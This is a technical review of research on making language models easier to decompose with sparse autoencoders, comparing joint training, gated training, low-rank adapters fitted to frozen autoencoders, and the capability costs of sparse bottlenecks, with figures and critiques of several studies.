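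The regularised models even predicted text slightly better than the controls after the same number of training steps at the same learning rate. Lai and Heimersheim suspect that the SAE losses reduced overfitting, which is learning the training text itself at the expense of patterns that hold in new text. The Shakespeare corpus is so small that their model trains on it several times and overfits easily. They do not know whether models trained on larger datasets would behave the same way.

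If the overfitting explanation is right, the SAE result is also harder to interpret. An overfitted control model may store details of memorised passages, which could take extra latents to encode. Some of the fresh SAEs' advantage might then come from reduced memorisation, and a more ordinary remedy such as stopping training earlier might produce part of it without the SAE losses. The published comparison is between models trained with and without those losses, so it can't separate a benefit specific to them from a benefit of regularisation in general.

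The size of the effect also depends on the coefficients, which Lai and Heimersheim chose to amplify it. They know that larger coefficients start to harm prediction, but they had not studied smaller ones because the experiments were tedious to configure. They expect a useful range between the two extremes, but have explored only part of it.

#### Why they set the original SAEs aside

Lai and Heimersheim used fresh SAEs to show that the model's weights had changed, not because the original SAEs were bad. In the discussion under their post, Lai mentions separate experiments with Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. Those experiments use the values from the original SAEs.

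This does not test the suspicion that training an SAE alongside the model makes the SAE look better than it is. One could test that by scoring the original SAE and a freshly trained one on the same regularised model at the same L0. If the original did much better, its advantage would be specific to that pairing of SAE and model. The published graphs show only that a substantial part of the benefit remains when the SAE is trained afterwards.

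#### How much was there to gain?

An ordinary model this small may already be fairly easy to encode. *Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM* describes a 216,000-parameter character model with the same number of blocks and the same activation size, also trained on Shakespeare. The post describes no joint training. It uses JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent stays at zero until it passes a learned threshold, and they were trained based on their effect on the model's output. With an L0 of about 10, each layer's loss gap was under 0.05.

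These numbers aren't directly comparable with Lai and Heimersheim's because the SAEs and their training differ. But they suggest that a better post-hoc SAE could achieve some of the improvement from joint training without changing the model.

The debugger project also found many latents that seemed devoted to a character's position in the sequence. GPT-2 adds a position code to the residual stream, so an SAE has to use some latents to represent it. Joint training could lower L0 in such a model partly by simplifying the position code, which has little to do with how the model represents language. Most current models handle position differently and should not need to store it in the residual stream, so that part of any gain would not carry over to them.

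### A TinyStories model trained with temporary gates

Ferrao and colleagues tested whether forcing a model to use few of its parts during training would make it easier to interpret afterwards. They trained a model with eight blocks, 128-number activations and 3.6 million parameters, including the gates. The training data was TinyStories, a set of 2 million synthetic stories written with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old.

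The gates score the neurons and attention units for the current input and let only the top $k$ through. A hard choice like this has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the winners the same. Ferrao and colleagues therefore use the hard choice when computing the output and a smooth substitute when computing gradients, a trick known as a straight-through estimator. If $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$ are the lowest winning score and the highest losing one, the substitute is

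$$w_i = \frac{e^{(x_i-\gamma)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(x_j-\gamma)/T}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{x_k+x_{k+1}}{2}, \qquad T = x_k-x_{k+1}.$$

With scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and $k=2$, the model runs with the first two units on and the others off. For the gradient, $T$ is 1 and the four weights are about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so even the losing units get some signal and can win later. (The threshold $\gamma$ actually cancels out of the fraction. The gap $T$ alone determines how sharp the weights are.)

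The training loss is the sum of two prediction losses, one from the complete model and one from the model with its losing units switched off. Both losses update the model's weights and the gates. In the "local" version, each block selects its winning units from the information that has reached it. In the "global" version, the model processes the whole input once, then selects the winning units for every block and runs again.

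After training, Ferrao and colleagues switch the gates off, which leaves a standard transformer with all its units available. They contrast this with codebook features, an earlier method by Tamkin and colleagues that keeps a sparse bottleneck in the finished model and slows it down.

This training doesn't reward the model for having activations that are easy for an SAE to encode. If a fresh SAE still does better, the improvement can't come from the model exploiting weaknesses in an SAE's loss. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about joint training, because the pressure on the model didn't come from an SAE.

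#### What the fresh SAEs found

Ferrao and colleagues trained each SAE on the output of the feed-forward layer in the seventh block, with 16 latents for every number in the activation, or 2,048 in all. They used about 410 million tokens, and the same L1 coefficient and random seed throughout. The reconstruction score in the table is the loss recovered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better.

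| Model | L0 | Reconstruction score | Circuit edges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no gates | 7.22 | 0.63 | 79 | 5.73 |
| Global, $k=8$ | 5.22 | 0.65 | 70 | 6.97 |
| Local, $k=8$ | 5.00 | 0.72 | 36 | 6.47 |
| Global, $k=4$ | 4.90 | 0.67 | 41 | 6.73 |
| Local, $k=4$ | 4.01 | 0.65 | 30 | 6.58 |
| Global, $k=2$ | 4.57 | 0.71 | 30 | 6.66 |
| Local, $k=2$ | 4.90 | 0.70 | 54 | 6.55 |
| Global, $k=1$ | 5.48 | 0.66 | 38 | 6.49 |
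| Local, $k=1$ | 5.33 | 0.69 | 36 | 6.58 |

All eight gated models needed fewer latents than the baseline and had higher reconstruction scores. The largest fall in L0 was 44%, in the local model with $k=4$. A simple change of scale probably doesn't explain this, because the SAE settings rescale the inputs by their average size.

The baseline's L0 is 1.74 higher than that of the closest gated model, while the gated models differ from each other by at most 1.47, so chance alone seems an unlikely explanation. But all eight comparisons use the same baseline figure, and if it happened to be high, they would all exaggerate the effect. The results also don't improve steadily as the gates get stricter. Among the local models, L0 is lowest at $k=4$ and highest at $k=1$, which doesn't fit well with Ferrao and colleagues' statement that lower values of $k$ generally improve interpretability.

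The reconstruction scores are hard to compare between models because each is relative to how much the prediction loss rises when the layer's output is zeroed. If zeroing raises the loss by 0.1 in one model and 0.2 in another, a score of 0.65 means that using the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.035 in the first and 0.07 in the second. The model with the best L0 scored 0.65 and the baseline scored 0.63, which is too small a difference to tell which model's loss rose less.

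The SAE also covers much less of the model than Lai and Heimersheim's did. It reads only what the seventh feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. If the gates led the model to do more of its computation in attention or in other blocks, that layer might contribute less, which would make its output simpler. L0 would then fall at this layer even if the model as a whole were no simpler.

#### Circuits and neurons

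Ferrao and colleagues' other tests make it less likely that the change was confined to one layer. They used an automatic method called ACDC to find the circuit that handles sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", whose correct next word is "Anna". ACDC replaces the signal along each connection with the signal from an altered sentence, and keeps the connection only if this changes the output by more than a threshold. It kept 79 connections in the baseline and between 30 and 70 in the gated models.

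The main text of *Self-Ablating Transformers* says that a lower threshold gives fewer edges, but an appendix correctly says that it gives more. Both report a threshold of 0.03, so the error doesn't affect the comparison. Using a fixed threshold is a bigger problem, because it can produce a smaller circuit for a model that performs the task less confidently. Altering that model's inputs changes its output less, so fewer edges pass the threshold. A smaller circuit is better evidence of a simpler mechanism if the two circuits perform equally well.

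For the global model with $k=2$, Ferrao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to explain each neuron and then predict its activity from the explanation. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.46 with the neuron's real activity, compared with 0.41 in the baseline. In another analysis, they drew a graph of the tokens that activate each neuron, and the graphs were much sparser in the gated model at every layer. They also measured how narrowly neurons respond in that analysis. The gated model's neurons were more specialised from the fifth block on, but less specialised in the first and fourth blocks.

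#### Worse prediction and an unclear measure of sparsity

The gated models predicted text less well than the baseline, with perplexities between 6.47 and 6.97 compared with 5.73. Ferrao and colleagues state that perplexity rose by no more than 20%, but by their figures it rose by almost 22% for the global model with $k=8$. The smallest rise was 13%.

A model that predicts less well may have less information in its activations for an SAE to encode. The local model with $k=4$ saved about 3.2 latents per token, but its prediction loss was about 0.14 higher than the baseline's. Some of the missing latents could stand for information that the model no longer computes. A second baseline that predicted equally badly, perhaps because it was smaller or trained for less time, would have been a useful comparison.

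The paper's subtitle, *More Interpretability, Less Sparsity*, is based on an L1 norm that is hard to interpret. The norm was 0.62 to 0.76 for the gated models and 0.44 for the baseline. The introduction describes it as a norm of activations, but the methods section defines it as a normalised sum of the model's weights. Under either definition, the norm can rise because the same number of entries have become larger. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the gated models were less sparse in the sense of having more active units or more non-zero weights. The fresh SAE's L0 avoids this ambiguity because it counts active latents.

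### Did the models learn different features?

In both experiments, training changed the model's weights in a way a new SAE could detect. For Lai and Heimersheim, this answers the objection that only the original SAE had improved. But L0 and the loss gap can't show whether the model separated overlapping features, merged features that occur together, or dropped weak ones.

The prediction losses narrow down the explanations a little. Prediction improved slightly in Lai and Heimersheim's models, so any features they dropped can't have been very useful. Those features may have been the memorised details of an overfitted model. Ferrao and colleagues' models got worse at prediction, so they may have lost useful features. Merging is consistent with both sets of results.

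Neither group reports matching the directions in its fresh dictionaries with those from an ordinary model. The two kinds of model may have mostly the same features, represented more cleanly in one of them, or they may divide up the text differently. Average scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Inspecting the latents in a small model can also mislead. In the Shakespeare model of *Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM*, most of the latents in circuits seemed to mean different things at different strengths. One latent at layer 3 usually responded to the letter "y". When very active it stood for the word "my", but at its median strength it was more sensitive to words that begin with "t" or contain "h". This happened at an L0 of about 10, which Lai and Heimersheim also aimed for. Their fresh SAEs might find similar latents in a regularised model and still score well.

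### Are there larger or later replications?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment, in a larger model or in another small one. Some later work has the same aim but uses different methods.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, trains transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero. The researchers searched each model for the smallest circuit that could reach a target loss on a set of tasks, and they repeated this for a range of targets. The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Because the two models' losses match, worse overall prediction can't explain the sparse model's smaller circuits, which avoids a problem in Ferrao and colleagues' comparison. But this training makes the weights sparse and uses no SAE loss,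 so the result doesn't show what an SAE loss would do at the same scale.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) is closer in one respect, because it changes a language model to suit an SAE. It fine-tunes the model with low-rank adapters and adds a penalty that pushes feature directions towards right angles with each other. The features it reports kept the same position in the SAE's dictionary at every penalty strength, which suggests that the model had adapted around the existing SAE. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct then matched explanations of 2,000 features per SAE to one of five text snippets. It was correct between 37% and 47% of the time, against 20% for guessing, with no significant difference between penalty strengths. These SAEs took part in the fine-tuning, so the scores don't show what an SAE trained afterwards would find.

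The results with ten sets of models and fresh SAEs come from Lai's experiment with Heimersheim. Lai had earlier worked with Huang on a GPT-2 circuits project (2024), another proposal for using SAEs to train more interpretable models.

The extra computation is one likely reason nobody has scaled the method up. When a reader asked how much the SAEs added, Lai answered that it was "quite a bit more", and the post calls the method impractical unless taking the model apart is the main goal. Lai and Heimersheim suggested trying GPT-2 small next, probably by fine-tuning an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Lai later pointed to an approach that uses less computation and holds the SAE fixed while the model adapts to it, but still saw a need for methods that train both at once.

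## What happens when the model is adapted to a frozen autoencoder?

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, took a cheaper route than joint training and adapted finished models to frozen SAEs. They insert the SAE at its layer and train only low-rank adapters in the model, so that the output probabilities with the SAE in place, $\hat{y}$, match the original model's probabilities $y$ on the same text:

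$$\min_{\Theta}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{y}, y).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the adapters' weights, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, so a rank-64 adapter for a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix has 256,000 trainable numbers instead of 4 million.

The loss rewards the model for predicting well despite the SAE's errors. It has no reconstruction or sparsity term, so it doesn't directly reward simple activations. Suppose the SAE halves one feature, with a direction $g$ of length one, and reproduces everything else perfectly. A later layer with weights $W$ then receives that feature at half strength. Ignoring normalisation, adding $W g g^\top$ to $W$, a rank-one change, corrects this exactly. The correction works only because half of the feature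 gets through. If the SAE drops a feature completely, later layers can only estimate it from the other latents.

### Adapters before and after the SAE

If only the layers after the SAE have adapters, the SAE receives the same activations as it did before adaptation. Each latent's activation on a given token is therefore unchanged, so L0 can't change and the adapters can't distort what the SAE measures.

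Chen and colleagues used this arrangement for most of their experiments on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Those SAEs use JumpReLU, so adapters in earlier layers could change how many latents pass their thresholds.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, explains that adapters placed before an SAE without TopK can "cheat" on sparsity. L0, the number of active latents, has no useful gradient, and nothing in the loss penalises increasing it. For example, if a feature has strength 0.4 and its latent's threshold is 0.5, an adapter can raise the feature to 0.6, which activates the latent and improves the reconstruction but increases L0. In joint training, the L1 penalty instead pushes latent activations down.

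Chen and colleagues could put adapters in all layers when they used TopK SAEs, because these SAEs always keep the same number of latents. The model can't improve the reconstruction by activating more latents, but it can still change which ones are kept by strengthening some features relative to others. Only results with adapters in layers before the SAE bear on whether the activations become distorted, and it's easy to miss where the adapters were for a given result.

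### How much of the loss gap closes?

Chen and colleagues closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap on Gemma Scope SAEs with adapters only in later layers, trained on just 15 million tokens. The improvement was largest for SAEs with a low L0 or a small dictionary and for larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. They suggest this may be because these SAEs had a larger gap to begin with.

Adapters in only the layer right after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting every later layer, and adapters in a single layer further on achieved less. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism may be fairly simple. We would expect this result if the adapters mostly correct regular errors in the reconstruction, such as the halved feature above, rather than reorganise the rest of the model.

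The average also hides a lot of variation, as the prediction loss got worse on 37% of tokens. The adapted model may still have been more faithful to the original on some of these, because the adapters learn to match the original model's probabilities, not the actual next token. Where the SAE's error had happened to help the prediction, a more faithful model would have a higher loss. Even so, someone studying a particular behaviour couldn't assume that the adapters had helped on the text they cared about.

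The most striking results come from inserting several SAEs at once, as Lai and Heimersheim did in their compound test. Chen and colleagues used public TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, each with 50 active latents, and measured the model's prediction loss in nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms.

| SAEs inserted | Loss without adapters | Loss with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
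| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With seven SAEs, the unadapted model has a loss of 7.83, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 2,500 tokens, so it is essentially broken. The adapters lower the loss to 2.78, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 16 tokens, and restore most of the model's ability to predict text. With 15 SAEs, even the adapted model is very poor.

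The distinction between earlier and later layers doesn't hold here. The seven SAEs read every fourth layer, so an adapter in layer 6 comes after the first SAE and changes what the second one reads. The adapters may undo some of the first SAE's errors and bring the activation closer to those the second SAE was trained on, or they may move it somewhere new that is easier to encode, and the loss would fall in both cases.

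### Fixing the SAE instead of the model

Karvonen got a similar improvement without touching the model. The method trains an SAE on squared error as usual, then switches to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big).$$

The KL term compares the model's outputs with and without the SAE. The raw squared error was 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer, so the program resets $\alpha$ on every batch to make the two terms the same size. This short fine-tuning closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap.

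Karvonen found that, on Gemma-2-2B with a TopK SAE of about 65,000 latents, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than putting adapters in every layer of the model and much better than putting them only after the SAE. The comparison may be a little unfair to adapters, since these were rank 16 and Chen and colleagues found that higher ranks reliably lowered the loss further.

The gains from different fixes mostly overlapped. A small linear correction placed after the SAE achieved about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning the SAE, but it added very little when the SAE was already fine-tuned. Even a rank-2 change to the SAE's own weights achieved more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained only on squared error share an easily corrected source of error.

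If that is right, a smaller loss gap after adaptation is little evidence that the model has become easier to decompose, because much of the gap came from a fault in the SAE that training either the model or the SAE can compensate for. Adapters placed only after the SAE did worse, which suggests that changing the activations helped. But fine-tuning the SAE worked just as well on unchanged activations, so the model didn't need to become simpler for the gap to close.

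### Did the latents improve?

Chen and colleagues also ran SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful an SAE's latents are, on Gemma-2-2B with a TopK SAE and rank-64 adapters in all layers. The SAE's weights were the same before and after adaptation. If the adapters had been only in layers after the SAE, the latents would have been identical too, and the score on a test that uses only the latents could have changed only through randomness. The scores are therefore indirect evidence of how the adapters changed the activations.

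The effects were mostly small. A classifier's accuracy at recognising a concept from a single latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760, but its accuracy with five latents stayed at 0.875. Scores on a test of whether removing a concept's latents harms only that concept improved at all seven settings, and the best score rose from 0.372 to 0.412.

Another test removes latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify their profession. The best score rose from 0.448 to 0.526, apparently the largest gain on any of the tests, but only one setting improved much. The score rose from 0.400 to 0.526 with 100 latents removed and moved by less than 0.02 at the other six settings.

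The latents didn't become easier to describe. The automated interpretability score, which depends on a language model's explanations of latents, was 0.832 without adapters and 0.830 with them. Feature absorption worsened slightly, from 0.205 to 0.210. Differences this small, from one SAE on one model, could easily be noise, so they give no reason to think the latents became clearer or more muddled, even though the adapted model worked better with them.

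In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues amplified latents for four topics, including San Francisco and Covid-19, to steer the model towards those topics. This worked slightly better in the adapted model. The largest improvement was 2.5 points on a scale where the original log-likelihoods run from 0 to 100, and the others were below 1.

### What happens when the SAE is removed?

An adapter that compensates for an SAE's errors could make the model worse if the SAE is later removed. In the example of the halved feature, the adapted layer would then read the feature at twice its proper strength. The training loss wouldn't prevent this, because the SAE is always inserted during training.

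Chen and colleagues therefore tested their models with and without the SAE. The table gives the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Model and test | Original | Adapted, SAE removed | Original with SAE | Adapted with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
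| Gemma-2-2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 56.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 68.8 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

They conclude that adapting the model "does not harm general language model capability", which looks right on average. They also report four scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Across all three models and six scores, the adapted model without its SAE did better than the original in 15 of 18 comparisons.

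The main exception is Gemma-2-9B, whose MMLU score fell from 70.0 to 68.8. Each score has a standard error of 0.4, so if the errors are independent, the drop is about 2.1 times its standard error. Relative to its uncertainty, this is the largest change in either direction among the 18 comparisons, though one such result in 18 could still be chance. The data rule out serious damage on these tests, but they don't establish that adaptation is harmless for every model.

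Removing the SAE can also reveal much larger changes. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used almost the same procedure, but to change how the model behaves on its own. They trained a TopK SAE on a source model's activations as that model processed questions and answers, then inserted the frozen SAE into a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained adapters in every layer with a KL loss and then removed the SAE. In one version, they used the same model as both the source and the starting point for adaptation. Its average score on six mathematics and science tests rose from 41.18 to 48.06. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers gave 39.00.

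The two sets of AIME competition problems have only 30 questions each, so the ten-point gain on each set amounts to three more correct answers. But Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with SAEs at 26 layers, using a source model that had already been trained to reason better, and every average was above 45.

Wang and colleagues argue that the loss pushes the model's activations towards the ones the SAE learned from. The test scores can't confirm this, because adapters after the SAE could also have changed the model's behaviour. The explanation is also less convincing when the SAE was trained on the same model, since the model's activations were already the kind the SAE had learned from. The experiment does show that a model adapted to an SAE may behave quite differently from the original once the SAE is removed.

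### The same outputs by a different path

An adapted model may match the original model's outputs without computing them in the same way. Braun and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 for their end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to match a frozen model's outputs. They worried that an SAE might learn a direction that a later layer happens to transform usefully, even though the original model never uses it for that purpose.

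Suppose a later layer computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ from two numbers in the activation. The original activation is $(1, 0)$, which gives 1. If an SAE produces $(0, 0.5)$ instead, the layer still gives 1, but the result now comes from the second number rather than the first. A researcher who trusted the SAE would identify the wrong feature as the cause.

There were signs of this in GPT-2 small. An ordinary SAE at layer 6 and an end-to-end SAE had nearly the same loss gap, about 0.145. The end-to-end SAE needed only 27.5 active latents per token instead of 69.4, but it moved the activations at every later layer much further from the original ones. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starts also learned quite different features, whereas two ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. This suggests that many different sets of features can produce the same outputs.

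To discourage such detours, Braun and colleagues added a downstream reconstruction loss, which penalises differences at the layers after the SAE:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\lVert z\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2.$$

The SAE is at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers. The activation at layer $k$ is $a^{(k)}$ in the original model and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ with the SAE inserted. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\beta_l$ weight the sparsity and downstream terms. In the example above, if the two numbers reach the next layer unchanged, the squared difference there is $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$, so the loss now penalizes the detour. The SAE trained with this loss had an L0 of 36.8 and a loss gap of about 0.125. Its errors at later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE, and its features were again similar across random starts.

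Karvonen later saw something similar when fine-tuning SAEs. Using the KL divergence alone gave practically the same validation loss as combining it with squared error, but the reconstructions were significantly worse.

Adapting the model allows even more detours, because the layers that receive the reconstruction can change too. Chen and colleagues' loss has no downstream term, so they checked for detours afterwards. Over 500,000 tokens, they compared activations in the layers after the SAE with the original model's activations at the same layers, both before and after adaptation. Adaptation slightly reduced the average distance between them and slightly raised their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This is good evidence against the kind of large detour that Braun and colleagues found.

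The check can't rule out smaller changes. The changes in cosine similarity were only about a thousandth, and strong components of the activation dominate an average distance. A weak component that a later layer amplifies could take a new route without affecting the average much. The check also covers only the layers after the SAE, so it doesn't measure how adapters in earlier layers change the activations that the SAE reads.

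A test described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) could go further. It scores transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate what a feed-forward layer does to its input, in three ways. The first replaces one layer at a time. The second replaces all the layers at once but gives each transcoder the original model's activation. The third also replaces all the layers, but lets each transcoder's errors pass on to the next. Transcoders that truly copied each layer's computation would get similar scores under all three.

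A version of this test would suit the model with seven SAEs. If the adapters only correct each SAE's own errors, the adapted model should also work well with any one of the seven inserted alone. If it did much worse with only one, the layers and SAEs would have come to depend on one another's errors, and a circuit traced through all seven might not exist in the original model.

### No fresh dictionaries

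None of these studies appears to have trained a fresh dictionary on an adapted model. Braun and colleagues had no need to, because their model never changed. Chen and colleagues ran SAEBench with the same SAE their model had been adapted to, and Wang and colleagues judged their models by test scores after removing the SAE.

With adapters only in later layers, a fresh SAE at the original site would train on the same activations as the first one, so it couldn't reveal any distortion there. Inserting it into the adapted model could still show what the adapters had learned. If the loss gap were smaller than in the original model, the adapters would have learned to correct errors that SAEs have in common. Otherwise, they would have learned to correct errors specific to the SAE they were trained with.

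Adapters in all layers can change the activations, so training a fresh SAE would be as informative as it was for Lai and Heimersheim's Shakespeare model. The test would also use far larger models.

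## How much capability does the model lose?

Joint training optimizes one set of weights for two losses, so the model may predict text less well than a control model. Researchers measure this damage in several ways, and the same method can show almost no damage on one measure and a great deal on another.

### Three different costs

The **capability cost** is the finished model's prediction loss minus a control model's, with both running normally and no SAE inserted. The loss gap is separate and arises only when someone replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The **compute cost** is how many times more computation a sparse or regularised model needs to reach the same prediction loss as an ordinary one.

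Suppose a control model has a loss of 3.00, which rises to 3.25 with a post-hoc SAE inserted. A jointly trained model has a loss of 3.05, which rises to 3.12. Joint training cuts the loss gap from 0.25 to 0.07, but raises the loss without the SAE by 0.05. Someone who runs the model with the SAE inserted should prefer the jointly trained one. Someone who runs it normally, and uses the SAE only to inspect it, gets a slightly worse model. If the control had already reached 3.05 halfway through its training, joint training needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss, not counting the compute for training the SAE.

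A sparse model can also match a dense model's capability only because it is bigger. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, varying the number of neurons in each feed-forward layer and the number that could be active at once. A model with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only eight were active, had the same loss as a dense model with 1,024, so it needed feed-forward layers eight times as wide. It also has to score all 8,192 neurons on every token to find the top eight, so leaving the others off saves little of the extra computation.

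Small differences in loss can stand for large differences in size or compute. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the losses of their models with

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of feed-forward neurons divided by the length of the activation, and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Doubling $M$ lowers the loss by only 2.6%, or about 0.04 nats at the losses these models reached. A capability cost of 0.04 nats sounds negligible, but in these models it would cancel the benefit of doubling the width of every feed-forward layer.

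### How the data can hide a cost

When a model trains on the same text many times, overfitting can make a loss of capability look like a gain. Lai and Heimersheim's regularised models predicted Shakespeare slightly better than their controls, while Ferrao and colleagues' gated models did worse than their baseline on the much larger TinyStories. Suppose the SAE loss terms raise a model's prediction loss by 0.05 nats by removing useful features, but lower it by 0.06 by preventing memorisation. The comparison would show an improvement of 0.01. A model that sees each text only once would memorise little anyway, so most of the 0.05 increase would show.

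Experiments with sparse weights show that a constraint can change how much a model gains from repeated data. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted a scaling law to 500 training runs with up to 16 passes through the data. If a model sees $U$ different tokens and then repeats them $R$ times, the law treats this as equivalent to

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

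fresh tokens. A larger $R^*$ means that repeated text stays useful for longer. It was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 for models in which half the weights were zero. Sixteen passes, or 15 repeats, are then worth about 5.3 passes of fresh text to the dense model and 7.1 to the sparse one, so a comparison on heavily repeated text flatters the sparse model.

Wu and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of non-zero weights, so the sparse models had more weights in total, and they used no activation penalty. We can't use their results to estimate how much repeated data makes joint training look better than it is, but the results are a reason to distrust measurements of capability loss made only on a small corpus.

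Simple data can hide a drop in capability even without repetition. A narrow dataset contains fewer features, so a sparse code may have room for all the ones that matter. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) forced the output of each feed-forward layer to be a sum of 100 vectors from a learned set. In a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, the loss was 1.57 with and without the constraint. In a 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, the constraint raised the loss from 2.41 to 3.03. Depth probably explains part of the difference, since the second model had 24 of these bottlenecks instead of one, but the TinyStories result alone would have suggested that the constraint does not reduce capability.

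The measured loss of capability also depends on which model is the control. Tamkin and colleagues started with a TinyStories model that had a loss of 1.82. Fine-tuning it on their version of the data lowered the loss to 1.57 without a bottleneck and to 1.66 with a bottleneck after the attention heads. The bottleneck model's loss is 0.16 lower than the original model's, but the effect of the bottleneck is the 0.09 increase over the model that had the same fine-tuning without one.

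### When the sparse code is the computation

A jointly trained SAE's description can stop matching what later layers use. A sparse bottleneck prevents this for the layers that read from it, because they receive only the code. The code is always part of the model, so inserting it creates no loss gap. Any capability the model loses appears instead as higher ordinary prediction loss or as extra compute.

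The guarantee covers only those layers. Most designs let information bypass the bottleneck, usually through the residual stream, and that information may not appear in any sparse code.

#### Codebook features

Tamkin and colleagues' method was an early version of this idea for language models. They took pretrained models and added a codebook, a learned set of typically 10,000 vectors called codes. The bottleneck compares the activation $a$ with every code by cosine similarity and replaces it with the sum of the $k$ most similar ones:

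$$a \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i .$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen codes. Unlike an SAE's latents, codes are either on or off, so very little information can pass through the bottleneck. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys 91 bits, whereas an activation of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can carry 16,384.

"Codebook Features" fine-tuned whole models to work with codebooks. The largest model had 410 million parameters and 24 layers, and was fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. In the versions that applied codebooks to attention, every attention head had its own codebook.

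| Model | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 |
| 410 million, attention codebooks, $k=8$ | 2.74 |
| 410 million, attention codebooks, $k=64$ | 2.55 |
| 410 million, feed-forward codebooks, $k=100$ | 3.03 |
| 410 million, feed-forward codebooks in 16 groups, $k=64$ | 2.57 |

With eight codes per head, the 410-million-parameter model predicted about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. It also processed 69% fewer tokens per second than the original model without codebooks, or about 50% fewer with a faster search method for choosing codes.

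The model's weights had to adapt to the sparse code to keep accuracy close to the original's. When Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with attention codebooks, it predicted 46% of next tokens correctly, compared with 51% for the original. When they froze the model and trained only the codebooks on the same prediction loss, accuracy was 31%.

They also added a reconstruction loss, with a weight of 1, to keep the codes close to the activations. They put a stop-gradient on the activation so that this loss trained only the codebook, and found the stop-gradient "important to avoid damaging the network's capabilities". They give no figures for the damage, so we can't tell whether a smaller weight would have avoided it. But this is a report from a real language model that a reconstruction loss can do harm when it also trains the model's weights.

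#### TopK language models

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained models that keep the 64 largest numbers in a layer's output and set the others to zero. Each position in the activation acts as a latent, so the models need no separate dictionary. They trained the models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, phased the constraint in over the first 20% of training, and left the last two layers dense.

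| Activation size | Layers | Dense perplexity | TopK perplexity | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The capability lost by using TopK more than doubles between 8 and 24 layers. Dense models improve a lot with depth and TopK models improve much less, perhaps because each extra layer has to pass its results on through another 64 numbers. Width helps TopK models more than depth does. The 24-layer TopK model with 2,048 numbers per activation is about as good as the dense one with 1,024.

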